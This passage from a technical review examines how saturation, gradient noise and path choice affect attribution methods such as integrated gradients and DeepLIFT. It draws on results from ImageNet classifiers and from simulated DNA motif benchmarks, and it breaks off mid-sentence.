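As all three inputs rise together from 0 to 1, the output reaches 1 a quarter of the way along and stays there. From the halfway point on, the gradients for x₂ and x₃ are 3 and −3, which cancel. Integrated gradients gives the three inputs scores of 1, 1.5 and −1.5, so the two scores largest in magnitude come entirely from the part of the path where the output is constant.

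In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020), Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues looked for saturation in trained classifiers. For each image, they found the first point α\* on the path from the reference to the image at which the logit had made 90% of its total change. They then split the integral there, which they call Split IG. The scores from the part before α\* add up to 90% of the change in output, and those from the part after it make up the other 10%.

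If integrated gradients mainly captured the stretch where the output rises, the left part would dominate the final map. The team tested this on 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three networks, using an all-zero reference and 200 steps. They measured each part's size by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared scores, so that positive and negative scores don't cancel. They also computed the cosine similarity between maps, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern and 0 when their patterns are unrelated.

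| Network | Average α\* | Norm of right part ÷ norm of left part | Similarity of left and right parts | Similarity of left part and full map | Similarity of right part and full map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

In all three networks, the full map resembles the map from the flat stretch more than the one from the rising stretch. The ratio of norms in the three-input function is about 2.4, close to Inception-v3's. With the split at 99% of the change, the right part is still 1.57 times as large as the left in Inception-v3, but the ratio falls to 0.76 in VGG-19.

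Miglani and colleagues explain the ratios by the length of the flat stretch. Each gradient there is smaller, but there are more of them, since the stretch covers 72% of the path in Inception-v3. Length may not explain everything, because in VGG-19 the two parts are about equally long on average, yet the mean ratio is still 1.73. Averaging could account for some of that, since a few images with very long flat stretches can raise the mean. The split also locates the flat stretch only approximately, because an output that passes 90% can overshoot and come back.

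The team then tested which part gives the better map. To measure faithfulness, they removed pixels in order of importance, then in reverse order, and took the area between the two output curves. A large area means the ranking separates important pixels from unimportant ones. To measure sensitivity, they altered each image slightly in ten random ways and recorded the largest change in the scores, relative to the size of the scores.

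| Network | Faithfulness: left, right, full | Sensitivity: left, right, full |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.284, 0.157, 0.249 | 0.534, 0.671, 0.571 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.171, 0.088, 0.146 | 0.771, 0.915, 0.807 |
| VGG-19 | 0.142, 0.081, 0.128 | 0.597, 0.896, 0.712 |

The left part does best on both measures in every network. Gradients on the flat stretch are therefore noisy as well as uninformative, and integrated gradients includes them in its average. Averaging reduces random noise, and the mean of 100 independent gradients has a tenth of the noise of a single one. But a flat stretch has little signal, so even the reduced noise can dominate.

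This result differs from that of the 2016 paper, which found that the gradients for the camera were nearly zero at high α, because the two teams explained different outputs. The 2016 team used the softmax score, and at a score of 0.9938 the softmax multiplies the gradient of every logit by at most 0.0062. Miglani's team used the logit, whose gradients stayed well above zero. Explaining the probability can therefore suppress some of this noise when the network is confident, which is a small argument against the usual advice to explain the logit.

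Large scores that cancel can still be correct. In the three-input function, setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output by 1.5 and setting x₃ to 0 raises it by 1.5, so their scores are correct. The left part alone gives both inputs a score of zero. For real classifiers, the evidence that these scores are mostly noise comes from the faithfulness and sensitivity results.

### Shattered gradients

The noise may come from a problem that Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues found while studying why very deep networks are hard to train (*The Shattered Gradients Problem*, 2017). They built ReLU networks with one input, one output and 200 units per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient looked like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar gradients, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

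Gradients for different inputs become less correlated with depth because each layer adds another on/off switch between a unit and the output. The gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network whose units are all active. In the paper's model, a typical input activates half the units in each layer, and two typical inputs have a quarter of the units active in common, so a unit that is active for one input has a one in two chance of being active for the other. A path through L layers that is active for one input is therefore active for the other with probability 1/2^L, which is also the correlation between their gradients. After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001.

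Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decay. In a residual network, which uses skip connections, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, if the network also normalises its activations. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 or 0.1, depending on how heavily each layer's own output is weighted. In experiments on small photographs, the correlation also decayed more slowly in convolutional networks with skip connections than in those without.

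A saturated gradient is small over a whole region, while a shattered gradient can be large but changes unpredictably from one input to the next. Sarpong and Commey pair each fault with its own kind of averaging. Integrating gradients along a path deals with saturation, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many copies of the image with random noise added, deals with shattering. An image classifier can have both faults if its output is flat along the path and its gradients fluctuate there.

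Shattering may not be the cause of the noise Miglani's team saw. The theory describes networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. ResNet-50 is also the only one of Miglani's three networks with skip connections, so it should have the most stable gradients, but its scores were the most sensitive to small changes in the image. The networks differ in other ways too, including depth, so this result doesn't rule shattering out.

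### Weighting the path differently

The simplest repair is to keep only the left part of Split IG, which is the same as computing ordinary integrated gradients for the faded copy of the image at α\*. For Inception-v3, that copy is on average only 28% of the way from the reference to the photograph. The resulting map is cleaner, but it assigns no score to features that the network responds to only at higher contrast.

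Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, replace the sharp cutoff with a continuous weight. They multiply the gradient at each point by the slope of the output along the path:

IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ · dF/dα dα

The gradient contributes almost nothing to the attribution where the output is flat, because dF/dα is near zero, and much more where the output rises steeply. The steep stretch is often short, so most evenly spaced steps fall outside it. The method first computes the output at 50 points along the path, then places 50 gradient calculations where the output grew most. For one image, 31 of the 50 fell in the first fifth of the path.

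Walker and colleagues tested the new method on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance and measures the area under the curve of the classifier's score, so a lower number is better. The insertion test adds pixels to a blurred image in the same order, so a higher number is better. On ResNet-101, integrated gradients scored 0.181 for deletion and 0.498 for insertion, the left part of Split IG scored 0.148 and 0.535, and the new method scored 0.108 and 0.592. The new method came first in all four tests on each network. The comparison also included Guided IG, which bends the path by changing the pixels with the smallest gradients first.

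A smaller test on ResNet-101 separates the two changes:

| Method | Insertion, even steps | Insertion, adaptive steps | Deletion, even steps | Deletion, adaptive steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.513 | 0.532 | 0.167 | 0.146 |
| Integrated decision gradients | 0.546 | 0.586 | 0.135 | 0.110 |

The sampling deserves more credit than the paper gives it. The paper credits the weights with solving the saturation problem and treats the sampling as an aid, but on insertion the weights raised the score by 0.033 and the sampling then added another 0.040. On deletion, the weights contributed slightly more than the sampling.

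The weights break completeness, even for functions that never decrease, where the paper claims it holds. The scores sum to the integral of (dF/dα)², not the change in output. For the two-switch network at (3, 1), the scores are 3 and 1, which add up to 4, although the output rises by 1. The weights also break linearity, because doubling the output quadruples the scores. Where the output falls along the path, the weight is negative and reverses the sign of the gradients. For f = −x at x = 1, the score is +1 although x lowered the output.

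Walker's team justify the weights with a new axiom, which requires that a point on the path contribute nothing if the output isn't changing there. This treats contributions that cancel along the path as noise. In the three-input function, x₂ and x₃ must therefore score zero, although deleting either one changes the output by more than x₁ contributes.

### Taking a different path

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, blame the straight-line path instead. The path changes every pixel in proportion to its difference from the reference, whether or not the pixel matters to the prediction. A background pixel with a noisy gradient therefore accumulates noise in its score along the whole path.

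The method starts with the image to be explained and a reference image of another class. At each step, it changes the first image slightly so that the activations in the network's second-to-last layer move closer to those for the reference image. The altered images form the path, and the scores are computed relative to the last one. Pixels with little effect on those activations barely change, so their gradients are multiplied by small numbers. The output also falls quickly from the start, which shortens the flat stretch. Because this is still a path method, completeness holds apart from numerical error.

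On ImageNet, the area under the score curve as pixels were added rose from 0.476 with ordinary integrated gradients to 0.656 with IG², and the area for deleted pixels fell from 0.205 to 0.115. IG² changes the reference as well as the path, so avoiding flat regions does not explain all of the improvement. Expected IG, which keeps straight paths but starts them from real images, nearly matched IG² on deletion (0.116) but reached only 0.557 on addition. Zhuo and Ge report that the new path and the new reference each help on their own. The lead of IG² also varies with the data, and on maps of faults in silicon wafers DeepSHAP did better than IG² on deletion (0.029 against 0.036).

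The paper's hand-computed example, y = max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at (3, 3), shows redundancy rather than saturation, the problem the new path is meant to solve. With a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns x₂ no credit, while the new path assigns it some. But the output rises steadily along the straight line from the reference to the input, so nothing has saturated. Setting x₂ to 0 leaves the output at 3 because x₁ is enough by itself.

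### Handwritten digits

Saturation was much less visible in a 2017 experiment by Shrikumar and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer before its softmax, and classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. The task was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for example an 8 into a 3.

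For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. They erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 of them, or 20% of the image. They then measured how far this moved the log-odds from the original digit towards the target, over 1,000 images.

DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule did best, and using the Rescale rule on some layers made it worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient×input, and using ten intervals instead of five made little difference. Averaging the gradients should have helped if flat outputs or thresholds had been distorting them, so the team concluded that neither failure is common on MNIST.

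That conclusion is plausible for such a shallow network, and it fits the molecule network, which was flat only near the end of the path. It doesn't conflict with the ImageNet results, which come from much deeper networks. But the test detects saturation poorly. An average MNIST digit has only about 150 pixels that aren't black, and black pixels score zero under both methods. The limit of 157 therefore rarely matters, and the result depends mostly on whether each inked pixel gets a difference with the right sign. The test would miss flattening that shrank the differences without changing their signs. Fading the digits to black and plotting the logits would check for saturation more directly.

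### What pixel removal can't show

Most of this evidence, apart from the fading experiment and the norms, comes from removing or adding pixels. The best-known weakness of these tests is that they create unnatural images, but they have other weaknesses that matter for saturation.

Deletion tests use only the order of the scores. Integrated decision gradients can return scores that sum to four times the change in output without doing worse on the test. A good result therefore shows that a method has ranked a saturated feature higher, but not that it has restored the right amount of credit to that feature.

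These curves also give little information about redundancy. If a photograph contains two dogs and either is enough for the label "dog", removing the first leaves the score unchanged, and then removing the second makes it collapse. The curve would look the same if the score had depended only on the second dog.

The choice of replacement colour also affects the removal test. Miglani's team set removed pixels to zero and Walker's team set them to black, in each case the same value as the reference. The left part of Split IG uses gradients from images near the reference, and the removal test moves images towards that same reference. Some of Split IG's advantage could come from this match rather than from a better account of the original photograph. This objection doesn't apply to Split IG's lower sensitivity to small changes, which was measured without removing pixels.

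### Vision transformers

Almost all of these measurements come from convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to combine information across them, have since become the dominant design. Recent studies of vision transformers measure the quality of attribution maps more than the flatness of outputs, so they provide only indirect evidence about saturation.

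Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including convolutional ones and several kinds of transformer. They found that rankings of methods on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. One common measure of faithfulness hardly distinguished the methods at all. The advantage that integrated gradients showed on GoogLeNet therefore needs testing again on each new design. (The paper also uses the phrase "metric saturation", but this refers to inflated scores on a test of whether a map highlights the right object, not to flat outputs.)

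*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) says that vision transformers often have noisy gradients, and uses a method called LibraGrad to remove the parts of the backward pass that cause the noise. LibraGrad's developers trace the noise to attention and to layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a patch's features and divides by their standard deviation. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) found a related effect in the transformer ViT-B/16. Its method, which treats the attention pattern as fixed, scored 0.711 on a test of locating the object, but only 0.624 when full gradients were passed through the attention layers.

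Layer normalisation could also make a fading experiment harder to interpret. Multiplying all the inputs of such a layer by the same positive number leaves its output practically unchanged. A simpler function with this property is f = x₁/(x₁ + x₂), which equals ¾ at (3, 1) and stays there as both inputs are dimmed by the same factor. Its gradient×input scores at (3, 1) are 3/16 and −3/16, so neither score is zero even though dimming doesn't change the output. A vision transformer doesn't have this property exactly, because it adds biases and position information before the first normalisation. But a flat curve in such a network could partly reflect normalisation, so a useful measurement would record the size of the gradients as well as the output.

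## DeepLIFT's own tests on planted DNA motifs

Both DeepLIFT papers test the method on simulated DNA. The 2016 paper compares it with gradient×input and shows the result for one sequence. The 2017 paper compares six methods over a whole test set. In that test, gradient×input scores weak motif matches too high and misses some strong ones. Integrated gradients corrects the inflated scores but still misses some strong matches.

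### GATA and CAGATG

In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues generated sequences of 200 bases and trained a network to recognise the ones that contained both GATA and CAGATG. Each negative sequence had only one of the patterns, once or twice. Without the negatives that had two copies, a network could separate the classes by counting planted patterns instead of checking that both kinds were present.

The network had 20 filters that each read 15 bases at a time. A max-pooling layer kept each filter's largest value in every window of 50 positions, and two fully connected layers of 200 units combined the results. The area under its ROC curve (auROC) was 0.907, so it gave a random positive sequence a higher output than a random negative one 90.7% of the time.

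GATA is so short that, if all four bases are equally likely, about 54% of random 200-base sequences contain it by chance, compared with about 5% for CAGATG. This helps explain why chance patterns caused most of the network's mistakes. It also means that many positive sequences probably contained another GATA, which would make the planted one redundant.

The team then scored every base in the correctly classified sequences. For DeepLIFT they used an all-zero reference, after subtracting the average weight at each position of the first layer's filters. In the sequence they show, DeepLIFT gives large scores to both patterns, while gradient×input misses GATA. The paper doesn't report how many other sequences had the same problem, so this example shows that a trained network can produce this failure but not how often.

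The picture is also not a clean example of a dead unit, because the hidden layers used parametric ReLUs (PReLUs), which multiply a negative input by a learned slope instead of replacing it with zero. An inactive PReLU can therefore still pass some gradient backwards. Suppose the ReLU in the two-switch network had a slope of 0.1 below zero. With both switches on, gradient×input would give each one 0.1, for a total of 0.2, although the output would have risen by 1.1. On a plot scaled to larger scores, 0.1 could easily look like zero.

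Shrikumar and colleagues attribute DeepLIFT's better results to nonzero biases, which gradient×input handles badly. That is a reasonable guess, but a redundant GATA motif or two paths with opposite effects could also have hidden the pattern.

### Two motifs and three tasks

For the 2017 test, Shrikumar and colleagues used motifs for GATA1 and TAL1, two proteins that regulate genes in developing red blood cells. They again used sequences of 200 bases, drawing the background A, C, G and T with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. They inserted up to three copies of each motif at random positions that didn't overlap. They sampled each copy separately from a published motif model, so some matched the motif better than others.

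One network learned three yes-or-no tasks at once. A quarter of the sequences fell into each of these classes:

| Planted motifs | Task 0: both present | Task 1: GATA1 present | Task 2: TAL1 present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATA1 and TAL1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GATA1 only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| TAL1 only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper numbers the tasks 1 to 3 at first and 0 to 2 later. According to the SHAP paper's description of the same data, a sequence with a planted motif had one to three copies of it.

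The network had two convolutional layers, followed by global average pooling, which averages each filter's output over the whole sequence, and one fully connected layer. The fully connected layer must have contained nonlinear units, because changing DeepLIFT's rule there changed the scores, and the rules differ only at nonlinear units.

The reference was the background frequencies at every position. The team also used it for gradient×input and for Guided Backpropagation, which worked better on DNA when they multiplied its scores by the input's difference from the reference. Sharing a reference made the comparison fairer, since no method could do better merely because it had a better reference. The team also reports sensible DeepLIFT results with shuffled sequences as references.

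For each test sequence, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* took the five best matches to each motif by log-odds score and added up the attribution scores of the bases in each match. *deepexplain vs deeplift*, a Stanford notebook that uses the same simulation, has 800 test sequences. A test set of that size would give 4,000 matches per motif. No sequence had more than three planted copies of a motif, so at least two of its five matches were not planted, and these were usually weak matches that arose by chance. The test therefore shows how a method scores near misses as well as real motifs.

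### What a good method should show

Shrikumar's team listed five properties they wanted to see. For TAL1, they were:

1. High scores on task 2, which asks about TAL1.
2. Low scores on task 1, which asks only about GATA1.
3. Higher scores for stronger matches.
4. High scores on task 0, for GATA1 as well as TAL1.
5. Higher scores on task 0 when the sequence contains both motifs than when it contains only one.

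GATA1 should show the same pattern with tasks 1 and 2 exchanged. The paper calls the fifth property cooperativity.

The first two properties are useful together because they involve the same sequence and network and differ only in the task. A method that highlights anything resembling a motif would satisfy the first property but not the second.

Guided Backpropagation×input fails in this way, giving TAL1 positive scores on task 1. It also fails to show cooperativity, since TAL1 scores about as much on task 0 with GATA1 present as without it. (The paper lists this as a failure of the fourth property, but the description fits the fifth.)

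The table gives the results for the third property and for missed motifs:

| Method | Scores as TAL1 matches get stronger | Strong TAL1 matches missed on task 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation×input | Sudden jump, then little change | None |
| Gradient×input | Sudden jump, then little change | Some |
| Integrated gradients | Gradual rise | Some |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale in all layers | Gradual rise | Some |
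| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel in all layers | Gradual rise | None |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale in convolutional layers, RevealCancel in the fully connected layer | Gradual rise | None |

Of the last two versions, the one with RevealCancel in every layer gave more stray credit to bases outside the motifs, and using Rescale in the convolutional layers appeared to reduce it. The team explained this by noise in convolutional units that don't fire, but only after comparing the versions on this simulation, so the simulation isn't an independent test of the explanation.

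### Weak matches with strong scores

The sudden jump comes at a log-odds score of about 7. If the logarithms are natural, a sequence with that score is about 1,100 times as likely to come from the motif as from the background. Gradient×input assigns little importance to matches below that score and a lot to matches above it, but it assigns almost the same importance to a match just above it as to a much better one.

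This is the thresholding problem, and a single unit reproduces it. Suppose a filter's weighted sum equals the match's log-odds score, is 0 at the reference, and feeds a ReLU with a bias of −7:

| Log-odds score | Unit's output | Gradient×input | Rescale or integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.1 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 5 | 12 | 5 |

As the input rises from 7.1 to 12, the unit's output grows fiftyfold, but gradient×input less than doubles. Shrikumar and colleagues also found that gradient×input and Guided Backpropagation×input gave larger scores overall than the other methods, as expected from this arithmetic.

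One example sequence contains CAGTTG, a weak TAL1 match that arose by chance. Gradient×input and Guided Backpropagation×input both assign it too much importance, so a biologist reading the map could mistake it for a second binding site.

The plateau is much more likely to come from gradient×input than from the network. Log-odds scores describe the planted motif, and the network may have learned a cruder version that treats every match above 7 as equally good. In that case, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT should also have given those matches the same score, because their scores add up to the change in output. Instead, both methods' scores rose gradually on the same network.

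### Strong matches with no score

The other fault appears on task 0. Shrikumar and colleagues examined TAL1 matches with log-odds above 7 in sequences that contained both motifs. They counted a match as a false negative if its total score on task 0 was zero or less. Gradient×input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule all occasionally produced false negatives. Applying RevealCancel to the fully connected layer corrected them.

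Ordinary saturation doesn't seem to fully explain this. A network given three copies of TAL1 has more evidence than it needs, so its output can go flat, but integrated gradients and Rescale both handle flat outputs. Another cause may lie in what the fully connected layer had to compute.

Because a sequence can contain several copies of a motif, the network can't solve task 0 just by adding up its evidence and checking whether the total passes a cutoff. That would work if every sequence had at most one copy of each motif. Suppose each GATA1 adds a, each TAL1 adds b, and the cutoff is c. Three copies of either motif alone must stay below the cutoff, so a and b are each less than c/3. One copy of each then adds up to less than 2c/3, which is below the cutoff, although the answer should be yes.

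Average pooling only adds up the evidence from all positions and divides by a constant, so the fully connected layer has to apply a nonlinear function to the totals. Let g and t be the amounts of GATA1 and TAL1 evidence, each equal to the number of copies of that motif and 0 at the reference. The layer could cap each amount at 1 and add the results, giving min(g, 1) + min(t, 1), which is 2 when both motifs are present and at most 1 otherwise. Or it could compute min(g, t), which is at least 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise.

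The two designs give the same answers on task 0 but very different attributions. For a sequence with one GATA1 and three TAL1 copies, the TAL1 copies together would score:

| Method | Capped sum, min(1, g) + min(1, t) | Minimum, min(g, t) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1 | 0.5 |

The capped sum shows plain saturation, and only gradient×input misses TAL1. With the minimum, gradient×input, integrated gradients and Rescale all miss it and RevealCancel finds it, as in the experiment. The misses by integrated gradients and Rescale therefore probably come from the AND-like dependence between the two motifs. This is an inference, since the trained layer is surely more complicated than either formula. Saturation could still explain some of gradient×input's misses.

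RevealCancel differs from Rescale only when a unit receives both positive and negative changes. If replacing Rescale with RevealCancel in the fully connected layer restores TAL1's credit, then some units there must receive both, as the ReLU in the minimum network does. An AND alone isn't enough to cause the problem. In a network that computes ReLU(g + t − 1), both motifs increase the unit's input, and all four methods give credit to both.

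Cooperativity is further evidence against the capped sum, under which TAL1 would add the same amount to the output whether or not GATA1 was present. Every accurate method would then fail the fifth property, but Shrikumar's team name only Guided Backpropagation×input as failing it.

### Other explanations for the misses

Integrated gradients could have missed TAL1 for other reasons. Using too few steps along the path can miss an effect, and the path passes through fractional bases that no real DNA contains. *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* revisits this question with harder data. It finds that integrated gradients sometimes does worse than gradient×input and gives the straight path as the likely reason.

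Neither problem can explain Rescale's misses, because Rescale takes no steps along a path. The fractional reference it shares with integrated gradients is also an unlikely cause, because RevealCancel uses one too and had no misses. *deepexplain vs deeplift* marks sequence 731 as an example on which gradient×input, integrated gradients and Rescale all fail on task 0. A single shared cause would explain these failures more simply than a separate cause for each method.

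A programming error in DeepLIFT is also unlikely. The notebook computed Rescale scores with both DeepExplain and the inventors' own software for all 800 sequences and all three tasks, using an all-zero reference. The two programs' scores differed by at most about 0.0000033.

If the explanation based on the minimum is right, TAL1 should receive no attribution mainly in sequences with more evidence for TAL1 than for GATA1, and the reverse should hold for GATA1. Anyone with the simulated data could check this by counting the planted copies in the missed sequences. They could also replace all the TAL1 copies in each of those sequences with random bases and run the network again. If the output for task 0 fell, the network had been using TAL1 and the zero attribution was wrong.

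That second check matters because a network that generally uses TAL1 might still not have used a particular copy, especially when a better one was present.

### How the test counts a miss

The cutoff at zero is crude. According to DeepLIFT's documentation, a score near zero means an input had little influence, while a negative score means it moved the output below its reference value, and a false negative in this test could be either. A TAL1 match with a score of 0.001 would count as found, even if a GATA1 motif beside it scored 5 and nobody looking at the map would notice the TAL1 motif.

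Guided Backpropagation×input has no false negatives partly because it discards negative signals, so a matched motif has few ways to score below zero. Discarding these signals probably also explains its positive scores for TAL1 on task 1. Sequence 197 is the notebook's example of this indiscriminate highlighting.

A miss rate should therefore be reported with the rate expected by chance. A method that gave matches random signs would miss about half of them, and one that gave every match a positive score would miss none, but neither would reveal anything about the network.

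*Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) applies this kind of correction to tests of whether attribution finds the motifs of different proteins. The success rate expected by chance depends on the length of the motif and the size of the scoring window, and is 1.93 times as high for the protein CTCF as for MAX. The correction can also change which results look like failures. An earlier study had classed GATA1 as a failure, but it was the second-best recovered of five proteins, with a rate of 0.502 before correction and 0.479 after. SP1 and TBP were at or just below chance.

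The 2017 comparison largely avoids this problem because it scores every method on the same TAL1 matches. Comparing the miss rates for TAL1 and GATA1 would need more care.

### Several copies of one motif

RevealCancel's scores fall into tiers, so equally strong TAL1 matches can have clearly different scores. Shrikumar and colleagues traced the tiers to the number of TAL1 copies in the sequence. The presence of TAL1 contributes a certain amount to the network's output, and DeepLIFT divides that amount among all the copies.

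The minimum network shows how. With one GATA1 and one, two or three copies of TAL1, the output is always 1, and RevealCancel always gives TAL1 a total of 0.5:

| TAL1 copies | Score of each copy | Drop in output if one copy is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0 |

Both kinds of dependence occur here, since GATA1 and TAL1 are both necessary but the copies of TAL1 are redundant with one another. RevealCancel gives TAL1 a visible score in every row, but Rescale and integrated gradients fail to when TAL1 outnumbers GATA1. Even so, a reader cannot tell from any single score whether a copy was indispensable or had two others that could replace it.

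The tiers also weaken the third property, since a strong match that shares its credit with two others can score less than a weaker match on its own. Keeping only the motifs above a fixed score would tend to discard them from the sequences with the most copies. Averaging the scores over many sequences would obscure the same difference. DeepLIFT's documentation allows averaging but warns that an input can matter a lot in some examples and very little in others, and suggests that grouping similar examples may be more informative. For these data, the obvious first step is to group the sequences by the number of copies of each motif.

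## Harder simulated DNA and gradient noise

DeepLIFT's inventors chose the motifs, labels and scoring for the GATA1 and TAL1 test, and they kept the data simple, with two motifs at random positions in random DNA. In real regulatory DNA, by contrast, proteins often bind beside particular partners, and motifs tend to lie near the middle of a regulatory region. Eva Prakash, Avanti Shrikumar and Anshul Kundaje built simulations with both patterns for *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* (2022). Shrikumar and Kundaje also wrote the DeepLIFT papers, so this test is not independent, but some of the results go against their earlier advice.

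### Keeping the motifs and scrambling the rest

Prakash and colleagues started from measurements of chromatin accessibility, which show where a cell's DNA is open enough for proteins to reach it. For each of five human cell lines, they took 400-base stretches around accessible sites as positives. The negatives were stretches that are accessible in other cell types but not in that one. They then made simulated versions of these sequences:

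1. They searched the positives for motifs that are more common there than in the negatives, and located every match in both sets.
2. They shuffled each positive sequence in a way that preserves the counts of neighbouring pairs of bases (dinucleotide shuffling), which destroys any motif the search missed.
3. They put the matches back at their original positions.
4. For each negative, they shuffled a randomly chosen positive sequence and inserted the negative's own matches. Without this step, a network could partly separate the classes by their share of G and C.
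5. They searched again, to find matches that the shuffling had created by chance.

The same motifs occur in both classes, so a network has to learn which combinations and positions matter.

The team fine-tuned two published networks, Beluga and Basset, on each dataset. Beluga's auROC ranged from 0.795 to 0.845 and Basset's from 0.767 to 0.806, all below the 2016 GATA network's 0.907. Networks with these scores have only partly learned the rule, so some planted motifs may not affect their predictions.

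The team evaluated each attribution method by ranking the positions in each sequence by absolute attribution score and computing the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when motif positions rank above background. They used the 10,000 training sequences per cell line that Beluga most confidently classified as positive. Outputs are most likely to have saturated when a network is confident, so this choice should favour methods that handle saturation.

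### Which methods found the motifs

The benchmark covered 19 algorithms from six families, all explaining the logit. DeepLIFT tended to come first and in silico mutagenesis second.

Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient×input, the method it was meant to improve on. Using too few steps probably wasn't the cause, since 10 and 20 steps gave nearly identical results. Prakash's team attribute the problem to the straight path, which runs through fractional bases that were absent from the training data. When they followed the logit along the path from a shuffled sequence to the original, it didn't change smoothly and could first move away from its final value.

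A made-up function shows how this could put gradient×input ahead. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if two positions hold their motif's base and 0 if they don't, and let

f = x₁ + 6x₁(1 − x₁)x₂

The second term is zero whenever x₁ is 0 or 1, so on real DNA the output equals x₁ and x₂ is irrelevant. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), though, the output rises to about 1.6 before returning to 1. Integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, the reverse of the correct scores. Gradient×input gives x₁ a score of −5 and x₂ a score of 0. The −5 is far from the correct score of 1, but the result still passes a test that ranks positions by absolute size.

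DeepLIFT with shuffled references avoids this problem because it runs the network only on the sequence and its shuffled copies, all of which are possible DNA sequences. That may be why it outperformed integrated gradients here, although Ancona's team had found the two methods almost interchangeable on images and film reviews.

Using the RevealCancel rule in the fully connected layers gave about the same results as using Rescale everywhere, with a slight gain on Basset. RevealCancel had recovered all the motifs that Rescale missed in the GATA1 and TAL1 test, so its inventors are reporting that the advantage mostly disappeared on harder data. The scoring may hide some of the advantage, because an average over thousands of sequences hardly changes if a method misses one motif in a few of them.

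Prakash and colleagues offer two explanations for why in silico mutagenesis came second. Changing one base may not damage a motif enough to lower a saturated output, in which case mutagenesis misses features the network uses. Alternatively, some planted motifs may have no effect because they lack the right surroundings. Their low mutagenesis scores would then be correct, and DeepLIFT would be getting credit for highlighting motifs the network doesn't use. They suggest altering a window of several bases at once, which would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the output falls when the whole motif is altered but not when one base is changed, that supports the first.

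### Why GradCAM failed

GradCAM, a method from image recognition, did badly because it averages gradients over positions, a problem unrelated to saturation. It scores a position by how strongly a layer's filters respond there, weighting each filter by its average gradient. Suppose a filter responds with strength 1 at both positions of a two-position sequence, but the gradient is 2 at the first and 0 at the second. GradCAM uses the average gradient of 1, so it scores both positions 1, whereas multiplying each response by its own gradient gives 2 and 0. The averaging discards information that matters in DNA, where a motif's effect depends on its position and its neighbours.

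The comparison at the first convolutional layer supports this account. On Beluga, multiplying each response by its own gradient far outperformed GradCAM. On Basset, it did clearly better in three cell lines, slightly better in one and slightly worse in one. Basset's first filters span 19 bases and Beluga's only eight, so a single Basset filter can match a whole motif and depends less on what its neighbours detect.

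An earlier study by Zheng and colleagues found that a GradCAM variant worked well, but they tested it on simulated data with a single TAL1 motif planted in each positive sequence. TAL1's core is six bases long and fits inside one eight-base filter, so detecting it required little combining of filters. This is the clearest case of an easy simulation giving misleading results about an attribution method.

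### Choosing a reference for DNA

The choice of reference affected DeepLIFT more than the choice between Rescale and RevealCancel. Averaging over several dinucleotide-shuffled references consistently beat a fixed reference, and adding more shuffles helped until the gains tapered off after 20. (The paper's wording runs two fixed references together as "an all-zeros base frequency reference", but it plots all-zeros and base frequencies separately.)

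The network never saw either fixed reference in training. An all-zeros table has no base at any position, and a table of background frequencies has a fraction of every base at each position. If the network behaves strangely on either one, that affects DeepLIFT's scores. A shuffled sequence is possible DNA. It also keeps the original's base composition, so the scores concentrate on the order of the bases, which defines the motifs.

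However, the benchmark probably overstates the advantage of shuffling, because its background DNA and the best reference both came from dinucleotide shuffling. A reference will rarely match the background of a real genome so well.

Twenty shuffles is now a common choice. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* (2025) and *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* (2026) both use 20 dinucleotide-shuffled references with DeepLIFT.

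### A direction with no data

One-hot coding also adds noise to the gradient. The four entries at each position of a real sequence add up to 1. The points with non-negative entries that satisfy this condition form a simplex, a flat shape whose four corners are the real bases. Training constrains the network only on real sequences. Majdandzic and colleagues argue that the network's behaviour off the simplex is therefore arbitrary, and that this gives the gradient a random component perpendicular to the simplex.

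The example of shifted weights showed that a network's four gradients at a position can all rise by the same amount while its predictions on real DNA stay the same.

The correction removes this component by subtracting the mean of the four gradients at each position:

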